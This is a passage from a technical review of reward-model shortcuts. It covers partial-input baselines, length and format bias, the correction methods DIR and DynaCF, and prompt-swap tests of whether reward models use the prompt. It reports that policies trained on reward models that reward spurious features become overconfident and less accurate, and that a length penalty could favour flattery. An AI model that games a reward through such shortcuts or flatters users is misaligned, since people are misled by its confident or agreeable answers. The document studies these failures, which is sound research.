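Length is harder to classify. Long answers often contain more information, and if nobody has measured that information, length is a proxy for it and counts as relevant. If the list of features includes a measure of information, length may become spurious. As with the three-part split, the answer depends on the choice of data, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data alone can't fully determine which features cause quality. So even a response-only signal from a single feature can be partly legitimate and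 partly a shortcut.

### Partial-input baselines

Natural language inference researchers faced this problem before chat reward models existed. Each example in an inference dataset has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label for whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that interesting inference should depend on both sentences, and tests this by training a classifier on the hypothesis alone. A model trained on only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline.

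Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do better than chance on standard natural language inference datasets, including SNLI. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) attributes this to how crowd workers write hypotheses. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker can produce a contradiction by adding "not", a neutral sentence by inventing a purpose for the sale, and an entailed one by replacing specific people with a vague count. These habits leave patterns in the wording. The paper's classifier, fastText, treats a text as a bag of words and two-word phrases, so it performed well without doing anything that resembles inference.

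The method spread to other tasks. According to *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in inference data and models, Kaushik and Lipton beat the best reading-comprehension systems on several datasets with models that received only part of the input. In 2020, Sun, Guzmán and Specia studied one-sided input in translation quality estimation, where a model is supposed to judge a translation against its source text. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) recommends that developers of translation metrics report what happens when they remove the source, separately from the metric's agreement with human scores. It adds that a metric can react to a change in the source without understanding it, so more sensitivity isn't always better.

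When a partial-input baseline succeeds, the data contain a usable cue, but a model given the full input may not rely on it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction in its study of LLM judges. Testing whether the model relies on the cue requires an intervention on the full input, such as moving the cue while leaving the correct answer unchanged. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses the same question for inference models, which may still use the premise even when a hypothesis-only classifier succeeds without it.

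A baseline that fails is no proof of clean data either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by hiding the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Each label has three combinations of code words, and no single word gives it away. An arrangement like this one would work:

| | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has E | Hypothesis has F |
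|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has B | neutral | contradiction | entailment |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |

Someone who sees only the code word E has a one-in-three chance of guessing the label, but someone who sees both words can look it up in the table. In the most extreme version of the experiment, which uses just these nine combinations, a classifier given either half of the input alone does no better than chance. A model given the full input gets every label right without doing any inference.

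Preference data could contain shortcuts of this kind. Suppose annotators happened to prefer responses that repeat words from the prompt. A response-only scorer doesn't see the prompt, so it can't detect this repetition and might do no better than chance. A pair scorer could predict the labels well by counting shared words. In the three-part split, that count would belong to the match signal m(x, y), although it's a poor measure of whether a response answers the prompt.

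### How far can a scorer get without the whole input?

The most direct test would be to train a chat reward model on responses alone and report its accuracy on new prompts. A single arXiv search found no such study, but one may exist. The available evidence comes from experiments that remove something other than the prompt.

Qi and colleagues trained reward models from a small Gemma model on three preference datasets, keeping the prompt but only the first part of each response. They tested the reward models on RewardBench.

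| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| 50 percent | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| 40 percent | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| 33 percent | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 |
| 25 percent | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 |

Training on half of each response gave accuracy as high as or higher than training on full responses for two of the datasets, and slightly lower accuracy for the third. Accuracy in some categories changed much more than the average, though. With 40 percent of each Skywork response, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 81.0 percent on reasoning and fell from 80.7 to 70.4 percent on ordinary chat. Because these changes were large and in opposite directions, the half-point gain in overall accuracy looks like a coincidence.

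Qi and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is mostly in the early tokens, and warn that training on truncated data could improve benchmark scores while taking models further from what people want. But an early signal needn't be superficial, since the first sentence in the 9.11 example contains the whole answer. Truncation also preserves the length cue, because 40 percent of a long response is still longer than 40 percent of a short one. Since the models always received the prompt, the experiment doesn't measure how much they needed it.

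*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether style alone reveals which of two responses meets a user's personal criteria. The benchmark has 2,830 questions from individual users, each with one response that meets that user's criteria and another written to avoid them. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both. The researchers trained two simple classifiers on 80 percent of the users and tested them on the rest. One classifier received only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as prepositions and articles. The other received five numbers: length, mean sentence length, variety of vocabulary, density of punctuation and number of sentences.

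The two classifiers reached 61 to 65 percent, depending on the subject area. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to be evidence against a stylistic shortcut. But it is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and similar to many of the reward models they tested, which scored from about 49 to 76 percent. The classifiers had an advantage, because they trained on part of the benchmark and most of the reward models didn't. Even so, a score of 65 percent on this benchmark isn't clear evidence that a reward model can do more than a classifier based on word frequencies.

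They also had a language model paraphrase every response, and the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. That suggests the models weren't relying on exact wording. However, the accuracies before paraphrasing don't match the rest of the paper. The largest Skywork model has an accuracy of 62.0 percent in this test, but its accuracies in the three subject areas average 68.6 percent. That gap of more than six points is much larger than the changes from paraphrasing, so it's hard to rely much on this result.

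General quality may also explain some of the accuracy. Human annotators rated the responses that met the user's criteria at about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others at about 4.4. The gap in meeting personal criteria was far larger (about 4.9 against 1.5), but a response-only scorer could benefit from the helpfulness gap without knowing anything about the user.

The closest thing to a response-only reward model comes from emotion recognition. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied EmoPrefer, a dataset in which annotators watch a video clip and pick the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. The clip takes the place of the prompt. One of their models, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, takes a single description at a time as input, without the clip. On 1,625 pairs it scored 61.3 on weighted F1, a measure of classification performance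 that runs from 0 to 100. A Bradley-Terry model that did receive video and audio scored 58.2, but the two had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clip.

Yang and colleagues outperformed both with a much cruder predictor, a logistic regression that used only the lengths of the two descriptions and the names of the AI systems that wrote them.

| Predictor | What it receives | Weighted F1 |
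|---|---|---|
| Length only | Two lengths | 56.1 |
| Length and system | Two lengths, two system names | 65.8 |
| Text judge, 7 billion parameters | Both descriptions | 66.5 |
| Audio-visual judge, 7 billion parameters | Both descriptions, video and audio | 66.8 |
| System names shuffled | Nothing informative | 47.3 |

The judges don't see the systems' names, but they could infer them. A classifier based on word frequencies identified which of the seven systems wrote a description with 99.5 percent accuracy. The systems' win rates ranged from 32 to 79 percent, and every pair compared two different systems, so recognizing who wrote each description would always help predict the winner.

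The judges' errors suggest that they used this cue. On 552 pairs, the annotator preferred the description from the system with the lower win rate. The text judge chose the other description in 79.7 percent of these pairs and the audio-visual judge in 73.0 percent. Some systems may write better descriptions, in which case favouring them is sensible on average. But a judge that checked the descriptions against the clip should have agreed with the annotator on more of these pairs.

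Yang and colleagues then trained a reward model with separate outputs for length, system and everything else, penalizing any correlation between the third output and the other two. The third output alone scored 50.5, barely above the shuffled control. They acknowledge that the penalty may have removed real quality along with style. The labels are also noisy, since each came from one annotator. The results therefore show that a model can reach current scores on the benchmark without using the clips, but they don't establish that annotators ignored the clips.

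### Reducing length and format bias

Length bias can appear even when the preferred responses in the training data are shorter. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on the Skywork data, where preferred responses average 623 tokens and rejected ones 707. Its scores on the RM-Bench benchmark had a correlation of 0.533 with response length. The one-feature calculation at the start of this section would predict a preference for short answers, so the model must have learned something else that correlates with length, such as detail. Some of the correlation could be due to longer responses actually being better.

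A reward model can learn a format bias from very few examples. Li and colleagues added artificial pairs to about 71,600 ordinary ones. Of the combined training pairs, 0.7 percent favoured a response with bold text over an otherwise identical plain one, and 1.4 percent favoured a list. The model trained on this data preferred bold text 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent. The artificial pairs are presumably so effective because the two responses in each pair differ only in format, so no other feature can reduce the loss on them.

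Their remedy, DIR, tries to remove information about a chosen bias from the model's hidden states. For length, the bias label b records whether the preferred response in a pair is the longer one. A small auxiliary network q reads H, the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and estimates the probability of each value of b. Over a batch of B pairs, the reward model minimizes

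L = L_BT + λ · (1/B) Σ_i [ log q(b_i | H_i) − (1/B) Σ_j log q(b_j | H_i) ]

The first term in the brackets measures how well the network predicts a pair's own label, and the second measures how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. Suppose the preferred response is longer in half the pairs. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the bracket equals 1.10. If the hidden states contain no information about the label and the network always outputs 0.5, the bracket is zero. Training alternates between improving the network's predictions and changing the reward model to make the label harder to predict.

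In principle, this penalty can distinguish a length bias from a correct response to a request for length. In the eight-to-two dataset, under the "longer wins" rule, H points one way for the eight detailed requests and the opposite way for the two brief ones, which reveals b. A pair scorer whose final hidden state records only whether an answer has the requested length would have the same H for all ten and would receive no penalty. Some earlier methods penalize the correlation between score and length. They would also penalize this perfect scorer, because its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with length on these prompts.

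DIR reduced length bias modestly, lowering the correlation with length on RM-Bench from 0.533 to 0.468. It worked much better on format, reducing the preference for bold text to 51.2 percent and for lists to 52.0 percent, where 50 is neutral. Removing the artificial pairs from the training data did about as well on format but lowered accuracy in all four categories of a filtered RewardBench. DIR raised accuracy in three of those categories and lowered it in the fourth, from 98.3 to 93.0 percent.

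Li and colleagues also inserted the stock phrase "Yes, you are right." into 40 percent of the training responses, placing it in the preferred response 70 percent of the time. When they then added the phrase to rejected responses in the test set, the ordinary model was 82.6 percent accurate and DIR was 88.6 percent accurate. Adding a second penalty for length removed most of this improvement, lowering accuracy to 84.4 percent, although the model with both penalties had the best overall score on RM-Bench.

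Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, leave the hidden states alone and change how much each training pair counts. (RRM, another remedy, changes the pairs themselves by mixing prompts and responses from different examples.) Before training, simple rules produce variants of each preferred response with plainer formatting, wording or tone but, ideally, the same content. During training, DynaCF checks how far the current model's score gap moves when a variant replaces the original. Its sensitivity score s is the average size of this movement, plus a penalty for each variant that makes the rejected response win. The pair then gets the weight

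weight = max( 0.1, 1 − s )

If the gap is 0.9 with the original response and 0.3 with a plainer version, s is 0.6 and the pair gets 0.4 of its normal weight. A pair whose gap hardly changes keeps nearly all its weight.

The clearest gains were on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the smaller model went from being misled by style more often than not to performing at chance.

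The results depended heavily on when the sensitivity scores were computed. When they were computed once, before training, the smaller model got only 38.5 percent, worse than with no reweighting. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts the scores are supposed to detect.

DynaCF checks only the preferred response, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its rules may occasionally remove useful content. It could also mishandle prompts that request a particular format. If the prompt asks for a bulleted list, removing the bullets should lower the score, but DynaCF would treat the drop as a sign of a shortcut and reduce the weight of a pair that is one of the few in which format is part of the match signal.

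### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A scorer can detect length, formatting and a confident tone from the response alone. Suppressing one of these features doesn't necessarily make the scorer rely more on the prompt, because it can still use the others. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction shifts optimization pressure to another spurious feature without improving true quality.

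They demonstrated it by training a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracting a length penalty from the reward:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They ran training with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each. As λ rose, these measures changed as follows.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
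| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour the resulting confident answers.

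Substitution requires correlated features, which seem to be common. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore also favour flattery, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

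Benchmarks for reward models can't reliably detect substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases that share the same features, true quality, and scores both before and after the correction on a fixed test set. The cases differ only in the language model at the start of training. After optimization, one is a clean success, one a success with some substitution, one a harmful substitution and one an overcorrection. The starting model matters because the optimal policy is a reweighted version of it. The proof uses a simplified mathematical setting and shows that test-set scores can't guarantee success, not that they are uninformative.

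A correlation pooled over many prompts can also hide a different correlation within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. On the AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But after the correction, the four most advanced models favoured shorter responses to the same prompt, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Choosing the best of n responses means comparing responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one to check.

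Li and colleagues have partly tested DIR in the way this argument requires. They used their corrected reward model to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 66.2 over nine benchmarks, against 62.8 for the baseline. About three quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, which rose from 32.6 to 55.9, whereas it fell under Lamparth and colleagues' penalty. Responses to a set of difficult chat prompts also became shorter, from 754 to 679 tokens. But these tests cover accuracy, win rates and length, so they could have missed an increase in unwarranted confidence or flattery.

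Li and colleagues included a plain length penalty for comparison. It lowered MMLU from 72.3 to 65.1 and raised TriviaQA to 47.2, whereas in the GRPO experiment MMLU held steady and TriviaQA fell. The two experiments used different models, training algorithms and penalties, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that a penalty will lower the same benchmark score each time.

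DynaCF has been tested only on reward-model benchmarks, without any policy training, so it isn't yet clear whether it reduces shortcuts or replaces them with others. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to certify success. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select or train responses with at least two different starting models, then measuring true quality along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

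## Do trained reward models use the prompt?

A reward model can favour long or well-formatted answers and still use the prompt. Three studies tested how much the prompt matters by changing or deleting it and rescoring the same responses. In one, random prompts barely changed the score gap between two responses. In another, deleting a maths question had little effect on how often the top-scoring solution was correct. In the third, almost every response scored much lower under the wrong prompt. These results are compatible, because a wrong or missing prompt can lower all the scores without changing their order.

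### What each test can show

Replacing the prompt x with another prompt x′ lowers a response's score by

r(x, y) − r(x′, y) = [ c(x) − c(x′) ] + [ m(x, y) − m(x′, y) ]

The response stays the same, so the response-only signal q(y) cancels and any change in the score proves that the prompt affects it. But the change may come from the offset c and not from whether the response fits the prompt. If x′ is a random prompt from the same dataset, the offsets cancel on average, because every prompt is as likely to be a replacement as an original.

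For rankings, the gap between two responses under the replacement prompt matters more:

r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂) = [ q(y₁) − q(y₂) ] + [ m(x′, y₁) − m(x′, y₂) ]

Here the offset cancels. A gap that stays the same under many different prompts must come mainly from the response-only signal.

Deleting the prompt shows whether a reward model ranks responses the same way without it. If the scores change, the cause could be that the input is unfamiliar, since reward models are rarely trained on responses without prompts. If the scores don't change, it may be because the prompt can be inferred from the response.

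Putting the same instruction, such as "Please respond.", before every response keeps the usual input format. But almost any text is an acceptable reply to that instruction, so it is unclear what score a response should get.

Pairing a response with a random prompt creates a definite mismatch, but a model could usually detect it from the topic alone. Prompts with wording similar to the original make the test harder, but the response may also answer some of them. Changing a detail in the prompt, such as a number or the requested length, tests whether the model compares the response with the specifics of the request. The researcher then has to work out how the right score should change.

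The earlier test of the offset, which gives every prompt the same stock reply, is also a useful control for these tests. If a model scored the original prompts higher than their replacements whatever the response, its scores would fall after a swap even if it never compared the prompt with the response.

### Score gaps under random prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two of its training datasets. For each preference pair, they computed the score gap under its own prompt and again under randomly sampled prompts. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred on their original values. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which can keep falling even if the model ignores the prompt.

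The experiment tested only one model, on pairs it had already seen, so the model could have memorized which response won. It is also unclear how large the gap should be under a random prompt. Two answers about the capital of France are both useless to someone who asked for a poem, so a gap of zero would make sense, but an annotator forced to choose might still pick the better-written one. Still, it is suspicious that the gap kept its full size. If fit with the prompt had contributed much to the original preferences, removing it should have shrunk the gap.

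A harder case is a prompt that should reverse the preference. Mao and colleagues built such training data from a public preference dataset. If the preferred response was the longer one, they added an instruction to the prompt to be as short as possible. Otherwise, they added an instruction to be as long as possible. They then swapped the labels, so the same two responses appeared with opposite labels under prompts that differed by one sentence.

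A small Llama model trained on both the original and reversed pairs averaged 46.4 percent on RewardBench, compared with 52.0 for one trained only on the original pairs. Mao and colleagues estimate that its response-only signal had come to favour the responses people originally rejected. Their remedy, which postpones training on pairs that the response-only signal already ranks strongly, brought the average back to 51.6. They say the reversed preferences were easy to learn from length alone, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the shorter response wins under one instruction and the longer one under the other. A model that used the added sentence could have learned both sets of labels without conflict, but this one apparently didn't.

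### Deleting the question from a maths problem

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Yuhui Xu and colleagues studied reward models for mathematical reasoning, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They sampled 32 solutions to each question and measured how much a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores changed when they altered the question. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Replacing it with one from another problem changed them more, and replacing the original question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

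Part of this order is what a good scorer would produce. New numbers usually make a correct solution wrong, so its score should fall a long way, whereas deleting the question doesn't make the solution wrong. Unexpectedly, a completely different question, which also makes the solution wrong, disturbed the scores less than new numbers did. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that these models check whether the parts of the input are consistent with each other rather than whether the solution solves the problem.

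They then used the scores to choose the best of several solutions to each question, either 16 from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model or 8 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures below are average accuracies over four maths benchmarks.

| Solutions from | Reward model | No selection | Own question | No question | Another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
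| Qwen | Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama | Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama | Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

In the first row, deleting the question lowered the score by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 2.1 points gained by choosing the best of 16. In the other three rows, deletion removed 7, 29 and 23 percent of the gain. The Qwen results are also noisy. On MATH500, one of the four benchmarks, deleting the question raised accuracy in the first row from 85.4 to 86.0 percent, a difference of three questions out of 500.

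The last column shows that these models use the question. A response-only scorer would pick the same solution in all three conditions, so its accuracy would not change. When the solutions were paired with another problem's question, the Llama reward models did no better than no selection at all. A wrong question is therefore much worse than a missing one. This may be because every solution looks wrong next to an unrelated question, so all the estimated probabilities fall close to zero, leaving little difference to rank the solutions by.

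### Does a worked solution restate its question?

A missing question would do little harm if the solution contained the same information. In a made-up problem, a shop sells 12 boxes of 30 pencils and then takes back 45, and the question is how many pencils it has sold in the end. A typical solution would read, "12 boxes of 30 pencils make 360. The shop took back 45, and 360 − 45 = 315." Anyone could check this solution without seeing the question.

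Another solution might misread 45 as 54 and arrive at 306. Its arithmetic is correct, so the mistake can be found only by checking the question. On this account, deleting the question should cause larger losses when the wrong solutions contain misreadings than when they contain faulty steps. That would fit the larger losses with the Llama solutions if the smaller model misreads questions more often, but Xu and colleagues didn't classify the errors.

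The effect of new numbers also fits this explanation. The solution quotes the numbers in the question, so changing them in the question creates a contradiction. A model could detect it by checking whether the same numbers appear in both texts. Like counting shared words, this check would provide match signal without requiring any understanding of the problem.

In separate tests, Xu and colleagues removed the question and the part of the solution that restates it, but they never removed both at once. For the Llama model that scores whole solutions, cutting the first half of the steps lowered best-of-8 accuracy from 35.2 to 32.2, the same drop as deleting the question. Removing both would be a direct test, because if they contain the same information, accuracy should fall far more than when only one is removed.

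They also kept the question and cut everything in the solution except the final answer, which changed the scores more than any other cut. These models apparently rely on the written reasoning, even though a model could in principle solve the problem itself and compare answers. The scores may also have changed because a bare answer is an unusual input for a model trained on full solutions.

So the fact that deleting the question has little effect is weak evidence about how these models use a question when they have one. The result also may not carry over to chat, where responses vary a lot in how much of the prompt they repeat (for example, answering "The capital of France is Paris" rather than just "Paris").

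### Wrong prompts in chat data

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the most systematic prompt swaps. They scored the 1,038 responses in HelpSteer2's validation set under their own prompts and under four random prompts each. The mismatch margin is the average fall in score when the prompt is swapped, in standard deviations of the original scores. Match accuracy is the share of responses that score higher under their own prompt than under all four random ones, which would be 20 percent by chance.

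They repeated the test with the four prompts closest in wording, and with three prompts that a language model wrote to ask for something different on a related subject. Their six main reward models have 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Margin, random prompts | Margin, similar wording | Margin, related task | Match accuracy, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 | 3.09 | 2.16 | 99% |
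| Skywork (Llama) | 3.60 | 3.38 | 2.55 | 98% |
| Tulu-3 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 88% |
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 3.24 | 1.90 | 99% |
| URM | 3.25 | 3.11 | 2.16 | 99% |
| DPA | 3.37 | 2.94 | 1.77 | 94% |

For five of the six reward models, the average response's score falls by about three standard deviations, which puts a typical response below nearly all the scores in the original set. Tulu-3 is the exception. The type of label doesn't explain the difference, because Tulu-3 and both Skywork models were all trained on pairwise preferences. On the older HelpSteer data, match accuracy ranged from 86 to 99 percent across thirteen scorers, including three ordinary language models used as judges.

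The margins hardly changed when the random prompts were within 10 percent of the original's length, so prompt length doesn't explain them. Sensitivity to wording doesn't either, because paraphrasing a prompt moved scores up or down by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. Deleting part of a conversation had a larger effect than paraphrasing but a smaller one than using a random prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept only the last user message of a multi-turn conversation, the final response's score moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

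As a control, they replaced every response with "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." The original prompt then beat four random ones 19 to 21 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance, because a reply that is the same for every prompt can't distinguish the original from its random replacements.

The control is more informative for related tasks, because a language model wrote those prompts and they could differ systematically from real ones. Most of the models preferred the original prompt at close to the chance rate of 25 percent, but DPA preferred it 43 percent of the time and the Llama-based Skywork model 47 percent. So part of the related-task margin for these two models comes from the prompts themselves. With the real response, all the models preferred the original prompt at least 94 percent of the time, so most of the effect still depends on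 the response.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted all the scores together, with an effect for each prompt, an effect for each response and a fixed bonus when a response appears with its own prompt. This match bonus was 4 to 18 times the size of the response effect. When a response was paired with the wrong prompt, the choice of prompt affected the score about as much as the choice of response, so the prompt effects are not negligible.

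### How a score can fall while the gap stays

Suppose responses A and B score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under a wrong one. Both scores fall by 4, but the gap between them is still 2. A model would produce these scores if it gave 4 points to any response on the right topic, then added 1 for A and subtracted 1 for B based on the response alone.

The table compares this scorer with two others that give the same scores under the right prompt.

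| Scorer | Own prompt, A and B | Wrong prompt, A and B | Average fall | Gap, own then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic bonus plus response-only signal | 5 and 3 | 1 and −1 | 4 | 2, then 2 |
| Match signal only | 5 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 4 | 2, then 0 |
| Response-only signal only | 5 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 0 | 2, then 2 |

The mismatch margin can't distinguish the first scorer from the second, and the gap can't distinguish it from the third. If QRM-Llama3-8B works like the first scorer, it would have both the stable gaps that Mao and colleagues found and a large mismatch margin. It would still score A above B without the right prompt, much as the maths reward models mostly kept their rankings when the question was missing.

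In the notation used earlier, the 4 points belong to the match signal m(x, y), because a scorer needs both texts to tell whether the topic is right. But if every response to a prompt is on topic, they all get the same 4 points, which cancel in any comparison between them just as an offset would. The bonus in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's fit cancels in this way, because it is the same for every response paired with its own prompt. A ratio of 4 to 18 is therefore evidence that the models separate relevant from irrelevant responses very strongly, but it doesn't measure how much the prompt contributes to choosing between two relevant ones.

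The difference matters in the ten-prompt example, where eight prompts call for detail and two call for one sentence. Both answers to every prompt are on topic. A scorer that rewards on-topic answers and favors longer ones would have near-perfect match accuracy against prompts on other subjects, but would still get both of the one-sentence prompts wrong.

### Do the gaps really stay the same?

The reconciliation shows that the findings are compatible. It doesn't show that most reward models behave as it describes, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have evidence that many don't. Among responses to the same prompt, they measured the slope of reward score against human helpfulness rating, with both in standard deviations. The HelpSteer results are as follows.

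| Reward model | Own prompt | Fixed instruction | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Under random prompts, the slopes all fell by at least half, and for three models they changed sign, so better-rated responses tended to score lower. If the random prompts had left the gaps centred on their original values, the slopes would have stayed roughly the same.

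The reversal probably happens because good answers are usually specific. A detailed soup recipe is plainly out of place as a reply to a question about tax law, while a vague reply such as "it depends on your situation" could almost pass. After the swap, the better answer to the original question therefore fits the new question worse.

On HelpSteer2, the slopes under random prompts stayed positive but were mostly small. The Llama-based Skywork model's slope fell from 0.46 to 0.06. Tulu-3 kept the most of its slope, 0.23 out of 0.30, so it comes closest to the pattern that Mao and colleagues describe. It also has the smallest mismatch margin, as expected if it relies more on the response alone.

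The prompt seems to affect how most of these models rank responses, as well as the level of their scores. Mao and colleagues' result may hold only for QRM-Llama3-8B, or only when a model scores its own training pairs.

### When only a detail changes

Random prompts are easy to reject, so they don't show whether a model follows the details of a request. On 170 to 199 single-turn prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried three closer variants: a sub-question, a superset question and a version from a different domain. The results below are for the Qwen3-based Skywork model, whose margin against random prompts was about 3.4 on the same data.

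| Changed prompt | Margin | Original prompt scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | 1.15 | 77% |
| Superset question | 1.00 | 95% |
| Different domain | 2.67 | 99% |

The other models followed the same pattern. Across all six, the sub-question scored at least as high as the full question for 21 to 31 percent of responses. This may be correct, because an answer to the full question also answers the sub-question. The superset question is a clearer test because the response leaves part of it unanswered, and the models usually scored it lower. The penalty was appropriately much smaller than for an unrelated prompt.

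These tests compare one response under two prompts. In use, a reward model compares several responses under one prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, tests whether the model's choice among responses changes with the prompt. Each item has four responses that differ in style, and a language model writes a separate prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response, and another asks for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers, which suits a chatty one. All four responses are on topic under every prompt, so a reward model can't find the best one by favoring on-topic responses. A scorer that sees only the response would choose the same one under all four prompts and be right once.

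On *RMGAP*, the Qwen3-based Skywork model averaged 70.0 and the Llama-based model in the same series averaged 68.0. Both scores are far above what a response-only scorer could get by always choosing the same one of four responses, so the models do adjust their choice to the request. The Qwen3-based model also recognized the right prompt among random ones 99 percent of the time, but that figure would greatly overstate how well it follows instructions about style.

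### The end marker and the training loss

The mismatch margin also depends on the special token that marks the end of the response, where most of these models compute the score. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left this token out, the Qwen3-based Skywork model's margin fell from 3.16 to 0.51 and URM's from 3.25 to 0.28. The Llama-based Skywork model's margin fell less, from 3.60 to 2.22, and DPA's was unaffected because its format has no such token.

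The prompt and response were unchanged, but the scoring head read the hidden state at a token it hadn't been trained to read. A researcher who forgot the marker could easily conclude that URM ignores the prompt. Studies of prompt use are therefore hard to compare unless they format the input exactly as in training.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the training loss matters by training Qwen3 models of two sizes on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different losses. They ran each condition with five random seeds and measured the margin against random prompts.

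| Training loss | Margin, 0.6B model | Margin, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | 2.51 | 2.75 |
| Regression, prompt means shuffled | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| Regression, no prompt means | 2.30 | 2.38 |
| Bradley-Terry with the rating difference | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| Regression on 1 for preferred, 0 for rejected | 0.71 | 1.95 |

Ordinary regression gave a larger margin than Bradley-Terry at both sizes, and the two losses' results did not overlap across seeds. Training settings such as the learning rate explain only part of this difference. Regression still led by 0.4 to 0.7 when both losses used the regression settings or both used the Bradley-Terry settings.

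The unit of measurement explains some of the remaining difference between the margins. Each margin is measured in standard deviations of all scores, which include differences between prompts. For the larger models, about 54 percent of the variance in the Bradley-Terry scores lay between prompts, compared with 33 percent for the regression scores, so larger differences between prompts made the Bradley-Terry margin look smaller. Measuring both margins against the variation within prompts would shrink the difference from 0.75 to about 0.4. For the smaller models, the same adjustment changes almost nothing.

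None of these losses includes a mismatched example, so the penalty for a wrong prompt is a by-product of training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the offset mathematics doesn't predict the size of this penalty. The penalty doesn't seem to come from learning each prompt's correct average rating, because the larger model had its biggest margin when those averages were shuffled between prompts.

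The top four losses in the table use the size of the rating difference between two responses, while the bottom two use only which response won. A plausible explanation is that irrelevant answers get far lower ratings than slightly weaker ones. A loss that uses the size of the difference therefore pushes an irrelevant answer's score down further, which could teach the model a stronger penalty for irrelevance.

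A larger margin didn't lead to better rankings. Among the smaller models, the regression models ranked 69 percent of held-out HelpSteer2 pairs correctly and the Bradley-Terry models 73 percent. The larger models of both types ranked about 75 percent correctly.

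## Does training on mismatched prompts and responses help?

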